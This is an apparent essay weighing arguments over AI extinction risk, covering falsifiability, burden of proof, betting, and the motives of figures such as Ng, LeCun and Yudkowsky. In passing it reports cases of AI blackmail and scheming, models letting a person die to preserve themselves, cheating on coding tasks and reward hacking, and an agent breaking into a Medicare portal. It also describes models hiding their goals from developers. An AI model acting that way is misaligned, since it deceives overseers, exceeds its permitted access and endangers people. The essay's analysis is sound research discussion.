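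*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a stronger case by comparing forecasters of AI extinction to the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgement, and that they can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. This seems right, though the engineers had evidence of a kind the forecasters lack, because they could examine damaged seals from earlier flights.

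Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities lets others see who predicts AI progress accurately. Nobody will ever score a forecast of extinction, but people can score forecasts of the steps before it, such as Carlsmith's first premise or a trillion dollars of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves approve of forecasting milestones. This suggests that step-by-step estimates are more useful for checking each step against evidence than for calculating an overall probability. For example, if leading systems repeatedly failed to report one another's misconduct in tests, Ng would have a reason to raise his second estimate, and if they reliably reported it, Carlsmith would have a reason to lower his fifth.

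Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they believe would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also argued that a policy that suits a range of estimates should work if the risk turns out to be high.

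## The complaint that the claim cannot be disproved

In June 2023, Ng promised to talk to people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. That Halloween, he reported on those conversations in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter, The Batch. People had told him that a bad actor might use AI to create a bioweapon, or that an AI might drive humanity to extinction without noticing, as humans have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove that it couldn't happen, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

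Ng repeated the comparison to the Senate that December. Whether this complaint about falsifiability is fair depends on exactly what the worried researchers claim.

### Hostile aliens

Ng is right that nobody has to take a danger seriously just because they can't rule it out. Countless dangers can't be ruled out, and some of them contradict each other. For example, nobody can rule out that our radio waves will attract hostile aliens, or that they are the only thing keeping them away.

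Even so, evidence can bear on the alien story. Suppose strong signals began to leave Earth in 1936, and any hostile aliens who heard them would set out at once at almost the speed of light. Aliens 45 light years away would have heard us in 1981 and arrived in about 2026. Our survival therefore counts against such aliens within 45 light years, but not farther away. The evidence improves slowly and will never rule out the story as a whole.

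Evidence about AI is much easier to get. Researchers can examine AI systems, change how they train them and repeat the same test many times. People can also decide whether to build the next system, but they can't take back a radio wave once it has been sent. So Ng's comparison works against someone who says only that extinction could happen, but not against someone who makes a definite claim about how AI systems behave.

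### Four wordings of the claim

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| AI could cause human extinction | A well-tested theory that rules it out, or, more weakly, a thorough search that finds no way for it to happen |
| AI will cause human extinction at some time | No period of survival, however long |
| There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years | Ten years of survival, but only slightly |
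| AI systems trained in a certain way will seek power once they are capable enough | Systems trained in that way that reach a stated level of ability and do not seek power |

The claim that AI will cause human extinction at some time cannot be disproved, because the extinction could still lie in the future, just as a purple swan could still exist somewhere nobody has looked. The opposite claim, that AI will never cause human extinction, would be disproved if AI did cause it. Popper's logic therefore favours the people who deny the danger, since only their claim is falsifiable. But this is little use in practice, because nobody would be left to record that they were wrong.

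The claim that AI *could* cause extinction seems even harder to refute, but scientists do refute some claims about what is possible. The conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, so a patent examiner doesn't need to test every design. Ng is therefore too pessimistic about proving a negative. A good enough theory of what AI can't do would prove that it can't cause extinction, though nobody has such a theory. The RAND team's search for a path to extinction was a weaker test of whether AI could cause it.

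A claim that something exists can also become testable if it is part of a theory that predicts where the thing can be found. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that element 72, then undiscovered, would resemble zirconium. Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy looked for it in zirconium ores and found it in 1923. If careful searches of those ores had found nothing, that would have been strong evidence against Bohr's theory.

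Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10% within a decade, has a deadline but is still hard to refute. Popper knew that no series of results strictly contradicts a claim about probability, and proposed that scientists agree to reject such a claim when the results would be extremely unlikely if it were true. This works for dice, which anyone can roll repeatedly, but extinction allows only one trial. If you start out equally confident in an estimate of exactly 10% and one of practically zero, ten years of survival should lower your confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to 47%. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of surviving would take 29 decades to fall below 5%.

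Some predictions are also hard to test because the outcome is vague. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all for several kinds of catastrophe, and reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Even afterwards, people could disagree about whether that had happened, whereas extinction is at least a definite outcome.

The claim about power-seeking is the easiest to test, because it covers many systems, including some that already exist. But it applies to systems only "once they are capable enough", so whenever a system failed to seek power, a defender could say it was not capable enough yet. To prevent this, researchers could state the required level of ability in advance or predict how power-seeking changes as ability rises. For example, they could train a series of increasingly capable models by the same method, give each one ordinary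 tasks and count how often it tries to get access it doesn't need. If the rate stayed flat or fell as ability rose, that would count against the claim.

The experiments on reward-seeking had this form. Later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, as the theory predicted, but the effect did not appear in Olmo 3. So claims of this kind can fail a test. If such a claim passed, that would not show that AI will kill everyone, since a system that seeks power might not succeed, and later systems might behave differently.

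### The charge from Mechanize

The most developed version of the complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate ordinary work throughout the economy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* responds to critics who tell them that their work will destroy the world. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI extinction risk. They summarize its thesis as the claim that training methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, and that these AIs, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

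Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence. They also call the book's method "more theology than science", which they distinguish from calling it wrong. Belief in a flat Earth is false, they write, but at least it comes from misinterpreted observations.

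This is a reasonable standard for a claim about what training does to AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares had at least tried to meet it. An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of behaviour that they think their theory predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
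- Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect this if AIs have "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is distinctly human (Hitler, for example, was a real person) and that the behaviours are rare.

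The forum user S.K. answered Mechanize Work point by point in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. gives better examples of alien behaviour, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which nobody has explained well. S.K. also thinks that almost no ordinary person would start playing MechaHitler after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the instruction that reportedly led Grok to do so.

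Neither side says in advance what would count as alien, so each can fit the same behaviour into its own theory. To test the two theories, they would have to agree on a list of behaviours that people practically never show and then check how often new models show them. But the result might not matter much for extinction risk. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, because nobody shares all of that person's preferences. It matters more whether AIs acquire drives that their developers did not choose, and several items on the list suggest that they do.

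Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also say it would most naturally predict that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. These two charges seem to conflict. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable and the evidence counts against it. The charges are compatible only if the theory's defenders change it whenever a prediction fails. Popper accused Marx's followers of doing this. He thought Marx's early predictions were testable and had turned out false, and that they had then reinterpreted Marx's theory to save it.

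To support this accusation, Barnett and colleagues would need a clear early prediction and evidence that Yudkowsky or Soares later reinterpreted it, but they do not quote such a prediction. They write that the two men failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would make these models behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theories had always been compatible with the new evidence. They leave open whether the old claims changed or were always too vague to be proved wrong. Even so, a long record without successful predictions is a good reason to doubt a very confident forecaster.

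### Who predicted the cheating?

A theory also gains little support from a prediction that everyone else was already making. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues made this point against people who credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing the faults of modern AI. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published a paper on teaching a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive forwards along a straight section and then reverse along it.

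Reward hacking was therefore familiar to people who trained such systems before Yudkowsky's theory became well known. Claude's cheating on coding tasks confirms that the problem persists in much more capable systems, but it doesn't favour Yudkowsky's theory over the ordinary view that rewards are hard to specify. A prediction that his critics reject would be much better evidence if it came true. One candidate is that a model trained to stop cheating will cheat more cleverly as it becomes more capable, even if developers keep improving the training.

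### The Ponzi scheme and the coin

Yudkowsky had answered the charge of unfalsifiability in March 2024, 20 months before the Mechanize essay. His *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* is a dialogue about a fraud called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. Its spokesperson tells people to ignore elaborate theories and look at the fact that everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. An epistemologist replies that the owner may be honestly earning 20% a year, or he may be paying early investors with money from later ones. Past payments fit both theories, so anyone who predicts future payments from them is relying on a theory too.

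The spokesperson calls the theory of fraud unfalsifiable because the epistemologist can't say when the scheme will collapse. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin. If you think it always lands heads and he thinks it is fair, one tail would refute you, but no result would strictly refute him. That is not a reason to assume that every coin you find always lands heads. He concludes that being easy to falsify is convenient, but is not the only virtue a belief can have.

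He is right about this, but in the example some results would still count against the belief. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that the coin is fair and otherwise think it always lands heads. After ten heads in a row, your confidence that it is fair should fall to about 49%, and after twenty to about 0.1%. The results never strictly contradict the belief that the coin is fair, but they make it very improbable. A claim about AI can be testable in this weaker sense, and most forecasts can't be tested more strictly than that, but its defenders have to accept that some possible results would count against it.

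The fraud is also easier to investigate than the dialogue suggests. In 2005, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos told US regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, because its supposed strategy required more options contracts than existed in the whole market. Markopolos could not predict that the scheme would collapse in 2008, but his theory had consequences that regulators could have checked at once.

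Yudkowsky describes five possible stages of AI. Early models are too simple to think about wiping people out. The next ones talk openly about foolish plans to do so, until companies train them to stop. More coherent goals then appear, but training can still suppress some of them. Later models know what their developers want to see, and they hide their goals. The last ones expect to win, so they act and kill everyone.

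This account could easily become untestable. Good behaviour fits both models that are too simple to have dangerous goals and models that hide them, and bad behaviour fits the stages in between. Someone who chose the stage after seeing the behaviour could therefore explain any result. A proper test needs an independent way to identify the stage. Researchers might measure whether a model can deceive them when asked to, study versions that have not had the training that hides bad behaviour, or look for signs of deception in the model's internal workings.

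Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. That is reasonable, but if bad behaviour in a test would support their theory, good behaviour in the same test must count at least slightly against it. GPT-4's refusals, for example, were slight evidence of safety.

Unlike Yudkowsky's spokesperson, the founders of Mechanize offer a theory of why good behaviour will continue. They argue that evolution could change the human brain only through a small genome, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They conclude that an AI's aims should be much easier to predict from its training than human tastes were from evolution. One of their readers objected that developers control those connections only through a simple scoring rule and a fixed method of adjustment, both of which could easily fit into DNA.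 The experiments on emergent misalignment are relevant because they compare what developers trained a model to do with what it then did in other situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares do accept one limit on testing. They expect a gap between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to do it, and they write that safety methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try". If they are right, nobody can safely run the final test. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap will be so sharp. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. AIs of roughly that strength would give people time to find faults, and would provide a better, though more dangerous, test of Yudkowsky's theory than today's systems.

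### Betting on extinction

A deadline makes even a claim about aliens testable. Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?* (2026) describes a $1,000 bet with the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb on whether anyone will discover or disclose alien life or technology by the end of 2030. An ordinary bet on human extinction wouldn't work, because anyone who bet on extinction and won would be dead.

Two readers of Barnett and colleagues discussed a way around this, in which the sceptic pays the worried person now and the worried person pays back more later if the world is still here. Let the repayment be *k* times what the money would have grown to in the stock market. One reader put the chance that the other side would not pay at about 25%. With that risk, a sceptic needs *k* to be above 1/0.75, or 1.33. A worried person who thinks extinction has probability *p* expects to repay with probability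 1 − *p*, and should accept only if *k* is below 1/(1 − *p*). For *p* = 10% that limit is 1.11, which is below the sceptic's minimum, so they can't agree on terms.

In general, the two can agree on such a bet only if the worried person gives extinction a higher probability than the sceptic gives default. A lack of these bets is therefore weak evidence that people like Hubinger don't believe their own estimates. Bets on earlier events, such as whether an agent will copy itself to an outside server by a certain date, would avoid the problem because both sides could expect to be alive to settle them.

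### "Speculative" at the Munk debate

Mitchell called the risk speculative at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. Complexity Digest's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* gives the proposition as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The proposition specifies neither a date nor a probability, and an existential threat need not be a threat of extinction. Bengio and Tegmark could defend it by showing that the danger was large enough to take seriously, while LeCun and Mitchell could attack it as a prediction that catastrophe was likely. *Munk AI debate*, an analysis by a writer who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other. The audience moved slightly towards LeCun and Mitchell, though a large majority still supported the proposition.

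A claim that goes well beyond the present evidence is speculative, but it is untestable only if no evidence could ever bear on it. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a particle, now called the neutrino, to explain energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. His idea was speculative, and he feared that nobody would ever detect the particle, but Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956.

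Most speculative ideas do not turn out so well, so Mitchell had a fair reason to want more evidence. But in calling the claim speculative, she was criticizing the evidence available in 2023, not the kind of claim that Bengio and Tegmark were making. Her objection therefore belongs with the complaint that the fear is unsupported, and new evidence could answer it. LeCun also speculated at the debate when he predicted that large language models would soon become obsolete. His prediction would be testable if "soon" had a date. In late 2026, language models are still the basis of the leading AI systems.

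### Who has to prove what?

Ng's aliens play the same role as the teapot in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's classic argument that the burden of proof falls on the person who makes an untestable claim. In 1952 Russell imagined someone who said that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, was orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be absurd to expect people to believe it for that reason.

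The teapot analogy is a good answer to someone who says we must believe in a 10% risk because we can't refute it, but it is a poor guide to precautions. An undetected teapot would hurt nobody, whereas companies are building AI, and many of the people building it say it may be dangerous. We can be unsure whether a bridge is safe and still expect its builder to test it before we drive across.

Governments already put this burden on the makers of some hazardous products. Stuart Russell wants the same for AI. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* reports that Tegmark does too, and that he wants binding safety standards and the equivalent of clinical trials before release. Axios similarly writes that a 10% chance of doom can express enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but that almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

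These industries do not have to prove a negative. Airliner regulators, for example, require any system failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm this rate directly, because one aircraft would take more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers measure how often the parts fail and combine the rates. If an aircraft has two independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The makers thus support a claim about a very rare disaster with a theory and tests of the aircraft's parts.

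AI developers could not yet do the same. They have no reliable figures for how often a model's aims go wrong, and they can't assume that two safeguards will fail independently if the same clever agent is trying to get past both. A strict demand for proof of safety would therefore be very hard to meet. Sceptics could call the demand unfair because it might also stop harmless systems. Researchers who worry about extinction could answer that developers should not release a system if they can't estimate how likely it is to fail disastrously.

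Ng accepts a burden of proof for some products. In his Senate statement, he says governments should regulate applications such as medical devices and self-driving cars to make sure they are safe, but should not regulate the underlying technology. He compares a large AI model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, so he thinks it makes sense to regulate the device. The Medicare breach is a problem for this comparison because OpenAI's agent broke into the portal while doing research for the company, before anyone had turned it into a medical or financial product.

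### Infinite and finite stakes

Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that uncertainty about extreme risks, together with decision theory, leads to the precautionary principle. A common objection is that rational discussion becomes impossible if extinction counts as an infinite loss.

The objection is correct about infinite losses. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so a risk of one in a trillion would matter as much as a risk of one in two. Precautions would also carry an infinite expected loss, because slowing AI might prevent it from saving humanity from a pandemic or an asteroid, and we would have no way to compare the two.

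But the argument does not require infinity, and works even if we count only the 8 billion people alive now. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would lose 6 million lives. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion).

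Someone who accepts a risk of 10% should therefore support the delay if it would remove even a hundredth of that risk, but someone who accepts Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million should oppose it, because removing the whole risk would save only 800 lives on average. They disagree about the probability and about what a delay would achieve, and they can discuss both rationally. The calculation leaves out future generations, whose lives would make extinction a greater loss, and AI's many benefits besides preventing deaths.

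Economists have begun to treat the question this way. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari (2023) praised a paper on the subject as "admirably bold". He noted huge uncertainty about its underlying quantities but thought economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data.

### What could refute LeCun?

The sceptics also make claims that are hard to refute. LeCun wrote in 2019 that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". An asteroid would refute this if he meant it literally, so he presumably meant threats from technology. Any technology that threatened human existence by accident would then contradict his claim. That makes it falsifiable in Popper's sense, but people might not recognise such a technology as a threat until it had started killing them.

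Other technologies provide some evidence, since chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, threatened the whole planet by accident. Engineers working for General Motors developed them in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs might never have caused human extinction, so they do not refute LeCun. He could also point out that governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out.

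Emergent misalignment and several behaviours on Yudkowsky and Soares's list show that models can acquire harmful traits nobody designed, but LeCun can still say the most serious behaviour is different.

To test that without endangering anyone, researchers could put agents in a sealed simulation in which they seem to control something like a power grid or a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. The agents would have ordinary jobs, the safeguards LeCun recommends and no instruction to pursue a goal at all costs. The researchers would then count how often an agent carried out a plan that would have killed many people in the real world. If agents built by careful engineers did this repeatedly, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's claim.

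If it never happened in 3,000 varied runs, the true rate in such situations would probably be below 0.1%. That would support LeCun, though not conclusively, since companies run agents on far more than 3,000 tasks and a capable agent might realise it was in a simulation.

LeCun would also have to decide in advance what "explicitly designed" means. Suppose an agent in the simulation caused a disaster because its developers had rewarded it for keeping the power on at the lowest cost. He might say they had designed the threat, because they chose the objective. But people choose an objective or rewards for every AI system, so on that reading no result could count against him.

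## Explaining the fear by motives and psychology

Many people who understand AI fear that it could cause human extinction, which is odd if they have as little reason to as LeCun and Ng think. The two men blame the fear on science fiction, money, the human tendency to dwell on vivid disasters and, in LeCun's case, a philosophical movement.

### Ladders, phantoms and Baptists

In his Senate statement, Ng accepted that some people who warn about AI are sincere, but he listed three groups that gain from fear. Large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software can use fear to get licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. Charities can raise money to fight "the phantoms they conjured". Individuals can become better known and earn speaker fees.

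Ng suggested more motives in October 2024 in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. Some entrepreneurs, he wrote, use the danger to attract investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Companies and politicians can pose as saviours, and businesses that help others comply with regulations gain when legislators pass more of them. He had also watched people start with mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. He thought some then kept going because of commitment and consistency bias, the feeling that they must stand by their earlier statements.

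LeCun talks more about belief than money. He told Forlini in October 2026 that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. He called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia". He also pointed out that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with the movement. Her brother Dario, who runs Anthropic, denies being an effective altruist, and the company says its staff hold a range of views.

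The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar accusation in June 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he called some of the people who warn of doom "Baptists", meaning zealots from cult-like movements such as effective altruism. The term comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. In these terms, LeCun mostly attributes the warnings to zealotry, while Ng mostly attributes them to commercial interest.

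These explanations don't fit together very well. Ng thinks the industry spreads fear partly for publicity, but LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". LeCun has also given several explanations for Dario Amodei's warnings alone. The Decoder reported that, while still at Meta, he wrote that Amodei was either dishonest or corrupt, or had a "huge superiority complex". In 2026 he called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings, whereas a charge of dishonesty implies that he doesn't. Different people can have different motives, and a warning can attract investors while frightening customers, but explaining one person's warnings requires deciding whether that person believes them.

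### Vivid disasters and old novels

Ng took his psychological explanation from Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about the chance of a tsunami in California will picture tsunamis and so overestimate the chance. Ng argued that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were only 0.0001%, people asked to estimate it would probably give a higher number, and that even some AI scientists make this mistake.

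The bias is real, but Ng assumes in his example that the risk is tiny, which is the point in dispute. People can also make the opposite mistake. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that people who learned the odds of a gamble by trying it repeatedly, instead of reading a description, gave rare outcomes too little weight. One reason is that they often had not seen the rare outcome. If a town floods once a century on average, someone who has lived there for 20 years has an 82% chance of never having seen a flood there. Nobody has seen human extinction, so we can't tell from psychology alone whether experts' estimates are too high or too low.

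Calling the fear science fiction is also a way of explaining it, if the charge means that people got the idea from films. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy cities, and the following year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, and he referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing expressed this worry about 60 years before the name "effective altruism" existed.

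### Witnesses and arguments

A person's motives matter when we have to take their word for something. Coxon's resignation started the wave of fear in September 2026. Marcus thinks that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly believe, but that some of his other statements were speculative or outside his expertise.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and an engineer warns you about it. If she would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 25%. Now suppose you learn that she earns a bonus for warning people, and would have warned you 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. Her warning is then no evidence, so your estimate should go back to 10%. It should not go lower, because a warning from someone with a motive is not evidence of safety.

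LeCun's complaint about effective altruism is more useful as a point about independence. Ten independent witnesses, each as reliable as the engineer without her bonus, would raise your estimate from 10% to over 99.9%. If nine of them were only repeating the first, it should rise only to 25%, as it would with one witness. People who read the same books, take money from the same funders and work at the same few companies are somewhere in between, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

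People's motives and psychology don't affect an argument that anyone can check. Under certain conditions, Russell's coffee robot does better if it disables the human, and the algebra showing this is the same whoever pays Russell. Outsiders can't easily check a test that a company ran on a private model, so suspicion of the companies is a good reason to look for other evidence. Some exists. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in the Medicare portal, and a British government institute found that all five models it tested had cheated.

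Ng seems to accept most of this. He wrote in his letter that a specific person's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". He said this was why he rarely made policy debates personal.

### Do they mean it?

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for the companies' researchers. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's public reply to Coxon: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence, which was not good publicity for the company. Forlini also mentions a *Financial Times* report that staff at several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun cites such distress as a sign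 of paranoia, but even if he is right, their fear would still be sincere.

The motives of company heads are harder to judge. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In late 2023, when OpenAI was famous and needed far more money, he said he didn't think everyone would die. If fear were his best way of raising money, we would expect the reverse. A cynic could answer that fear helped him recruit donors and researchers to a new non-profit and became inconvenient once he had customers.

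Ng saw the warnings of September 2026 as another industry campaign for publicity and influence over regulation, but Constantin wrote on 17 September that The Next Web's own reporting had found people imitating each other rather than coordinating. Within days of Coxon's post, for example, tech workers were copying its format as a joke, with absurd claims in place of the line about extinction. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the researcher Lambert (2026) also describes the post's spread as unplanned. He thinks that the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's mathematical results had made the public more attentive, and that Coxon had no idea how far his post would spread. Both accounts come from the first ten days, so they can't show whether a company exploited the fear later. Lambert also writes that "fear sells", which supports Ng's point that alarming statements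 get attention, but not his suspicion of a campaign.

The fact that charities raise more money when people fear AI is only weak evidence against the danger, because they would have the same incentive if the danger were real. A malaria charity also raises more money when people are afraid of malaria.

### Who asked for which rules?

The ladder accusation rests on sound economics. If complying with a rule costs every company $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. Ng's accusation gained some support in May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models.

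But OpenAI was also lobbying European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act, as TIME reported the following month. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain harms. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

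So there was no common industry plan to obtain regulation. SB 1047 would also have been an odd way to keep out start-ups, because it targeted models that cost over $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford. It was a bigger threat to companies that release their models' weights. The Batch (2024) noted that the bill required a "kill switch", which is a problem for a model that other people can modify and run anywhere. Ng's concern for open models was therefore reasonable, even though one of the bill's main opponents was OpenAI, which sold access to closed ones.

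Michael Jordan's version of the accusation fits this record better. He told Cerf that calls for regulation were "theater" and that the companies wanted total control over how governments regulate them. He also suspected that once the companies went public, they would blame missed targets on having been busy saving humanity. A desire for control would explain why a company might request rules in general but resist a particular bill, though so would a sincere belief that the bill was bad.

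### What the sceptics have at stake

Businesses can also profit when people don't fear AI. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and questioned the motives of AI leaders who disagree. Nvidia sells chips used to train AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014, which LeCun also attended, to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that Facebook's work on AI was dangerous.

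Meta later released the weights of its Llama models, and LeCun, who worked there until late 2025, publicly defended open models. According to Constantin, his new company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry as an alternative to the language models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and investors have more reason to back it if they agree with him that language models are a dead end. LeCun was already a founder with a product to promote when he said, in a remark about job losses, that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", as reported in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026).

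Still, LeCun held these views long before AMI Labs existed. He called language models an off-ramp while Meta, his employer, was spending heavily on them, which is hard to explain by his salary. He also gives political reasons for wanting AI to be open. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he says there is "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people can be trusted to control AI.

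Ng runs AI Fund, which he started in 2018 with $175 million to create new AI companies, and such companies benefit from cheap open models and light regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) lists him as a co-founder of DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, which both teach AI, and he told the Senate that one harm of talk about extinction is that it discourages students from entering the field. But his interests are mixed, because he joined the board of Amazon in 2024, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Three years before he started AI Fund, he had already compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. In his letter, he encouraged people to be open about their motives and said he was "strongly pro open source".

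These interests are a reason not to take LeCun's or Ng's reassurance on trust, and the same is true of Anthropic's interests and its warnings. But they have no bearing on whether LeCun's guardrails would work or whether Ng multiplied the right probabilities.

### An explanation for every opponent

The four complaints are that the extinction claim is unsupported, false, premature or untestable. Evidence about people's motives can support only the first, and only where the claim rests on their word. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement gave no argument, so its force depended entirely on who had signed it and why. Ng fairly objected that it compared AI to nuclear weapons without giving a credible reason.

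Explanations by motive can also become untestable. Popper complained that some Marxists attributed disagreement to class interest, and some psychoanalysts attributed it to repression, so every critic seemed to confirm the theory. Something similar can happen with researchers who warn about AI. One who keeps a job at Anthropic has a salary to protect, while Jordan says that those who resign know they will attract attention and already have their stock options. If both staying and leaving count as signs of self-interest, nothing a researcher does could show that the fear is honest.

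A fairer explanation by motive or psychology would make testable predictions. If money explains the fear, researchers with no stake in the companies should be much less worried than those with one. If consistency bias explains it, few people should change their minds. Bengio doesn't work for an AI company, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Both became much more worried late in their careers, after decades of building the technology. Jordan objects to Hinton's argument itself rather than accusing him of wanting money. He says that Hinton is wrong to think we know how the brain works and can copy it in silicon.

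## What researchers believe, and what would change their minds

Turing Award winners disagree about the risk, so a reader who can't judge the arguments might ask which side the rest of the field supports. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a sceptic who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when people would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% said never.

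Etzioni wrote in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked the experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

### A median of 5%

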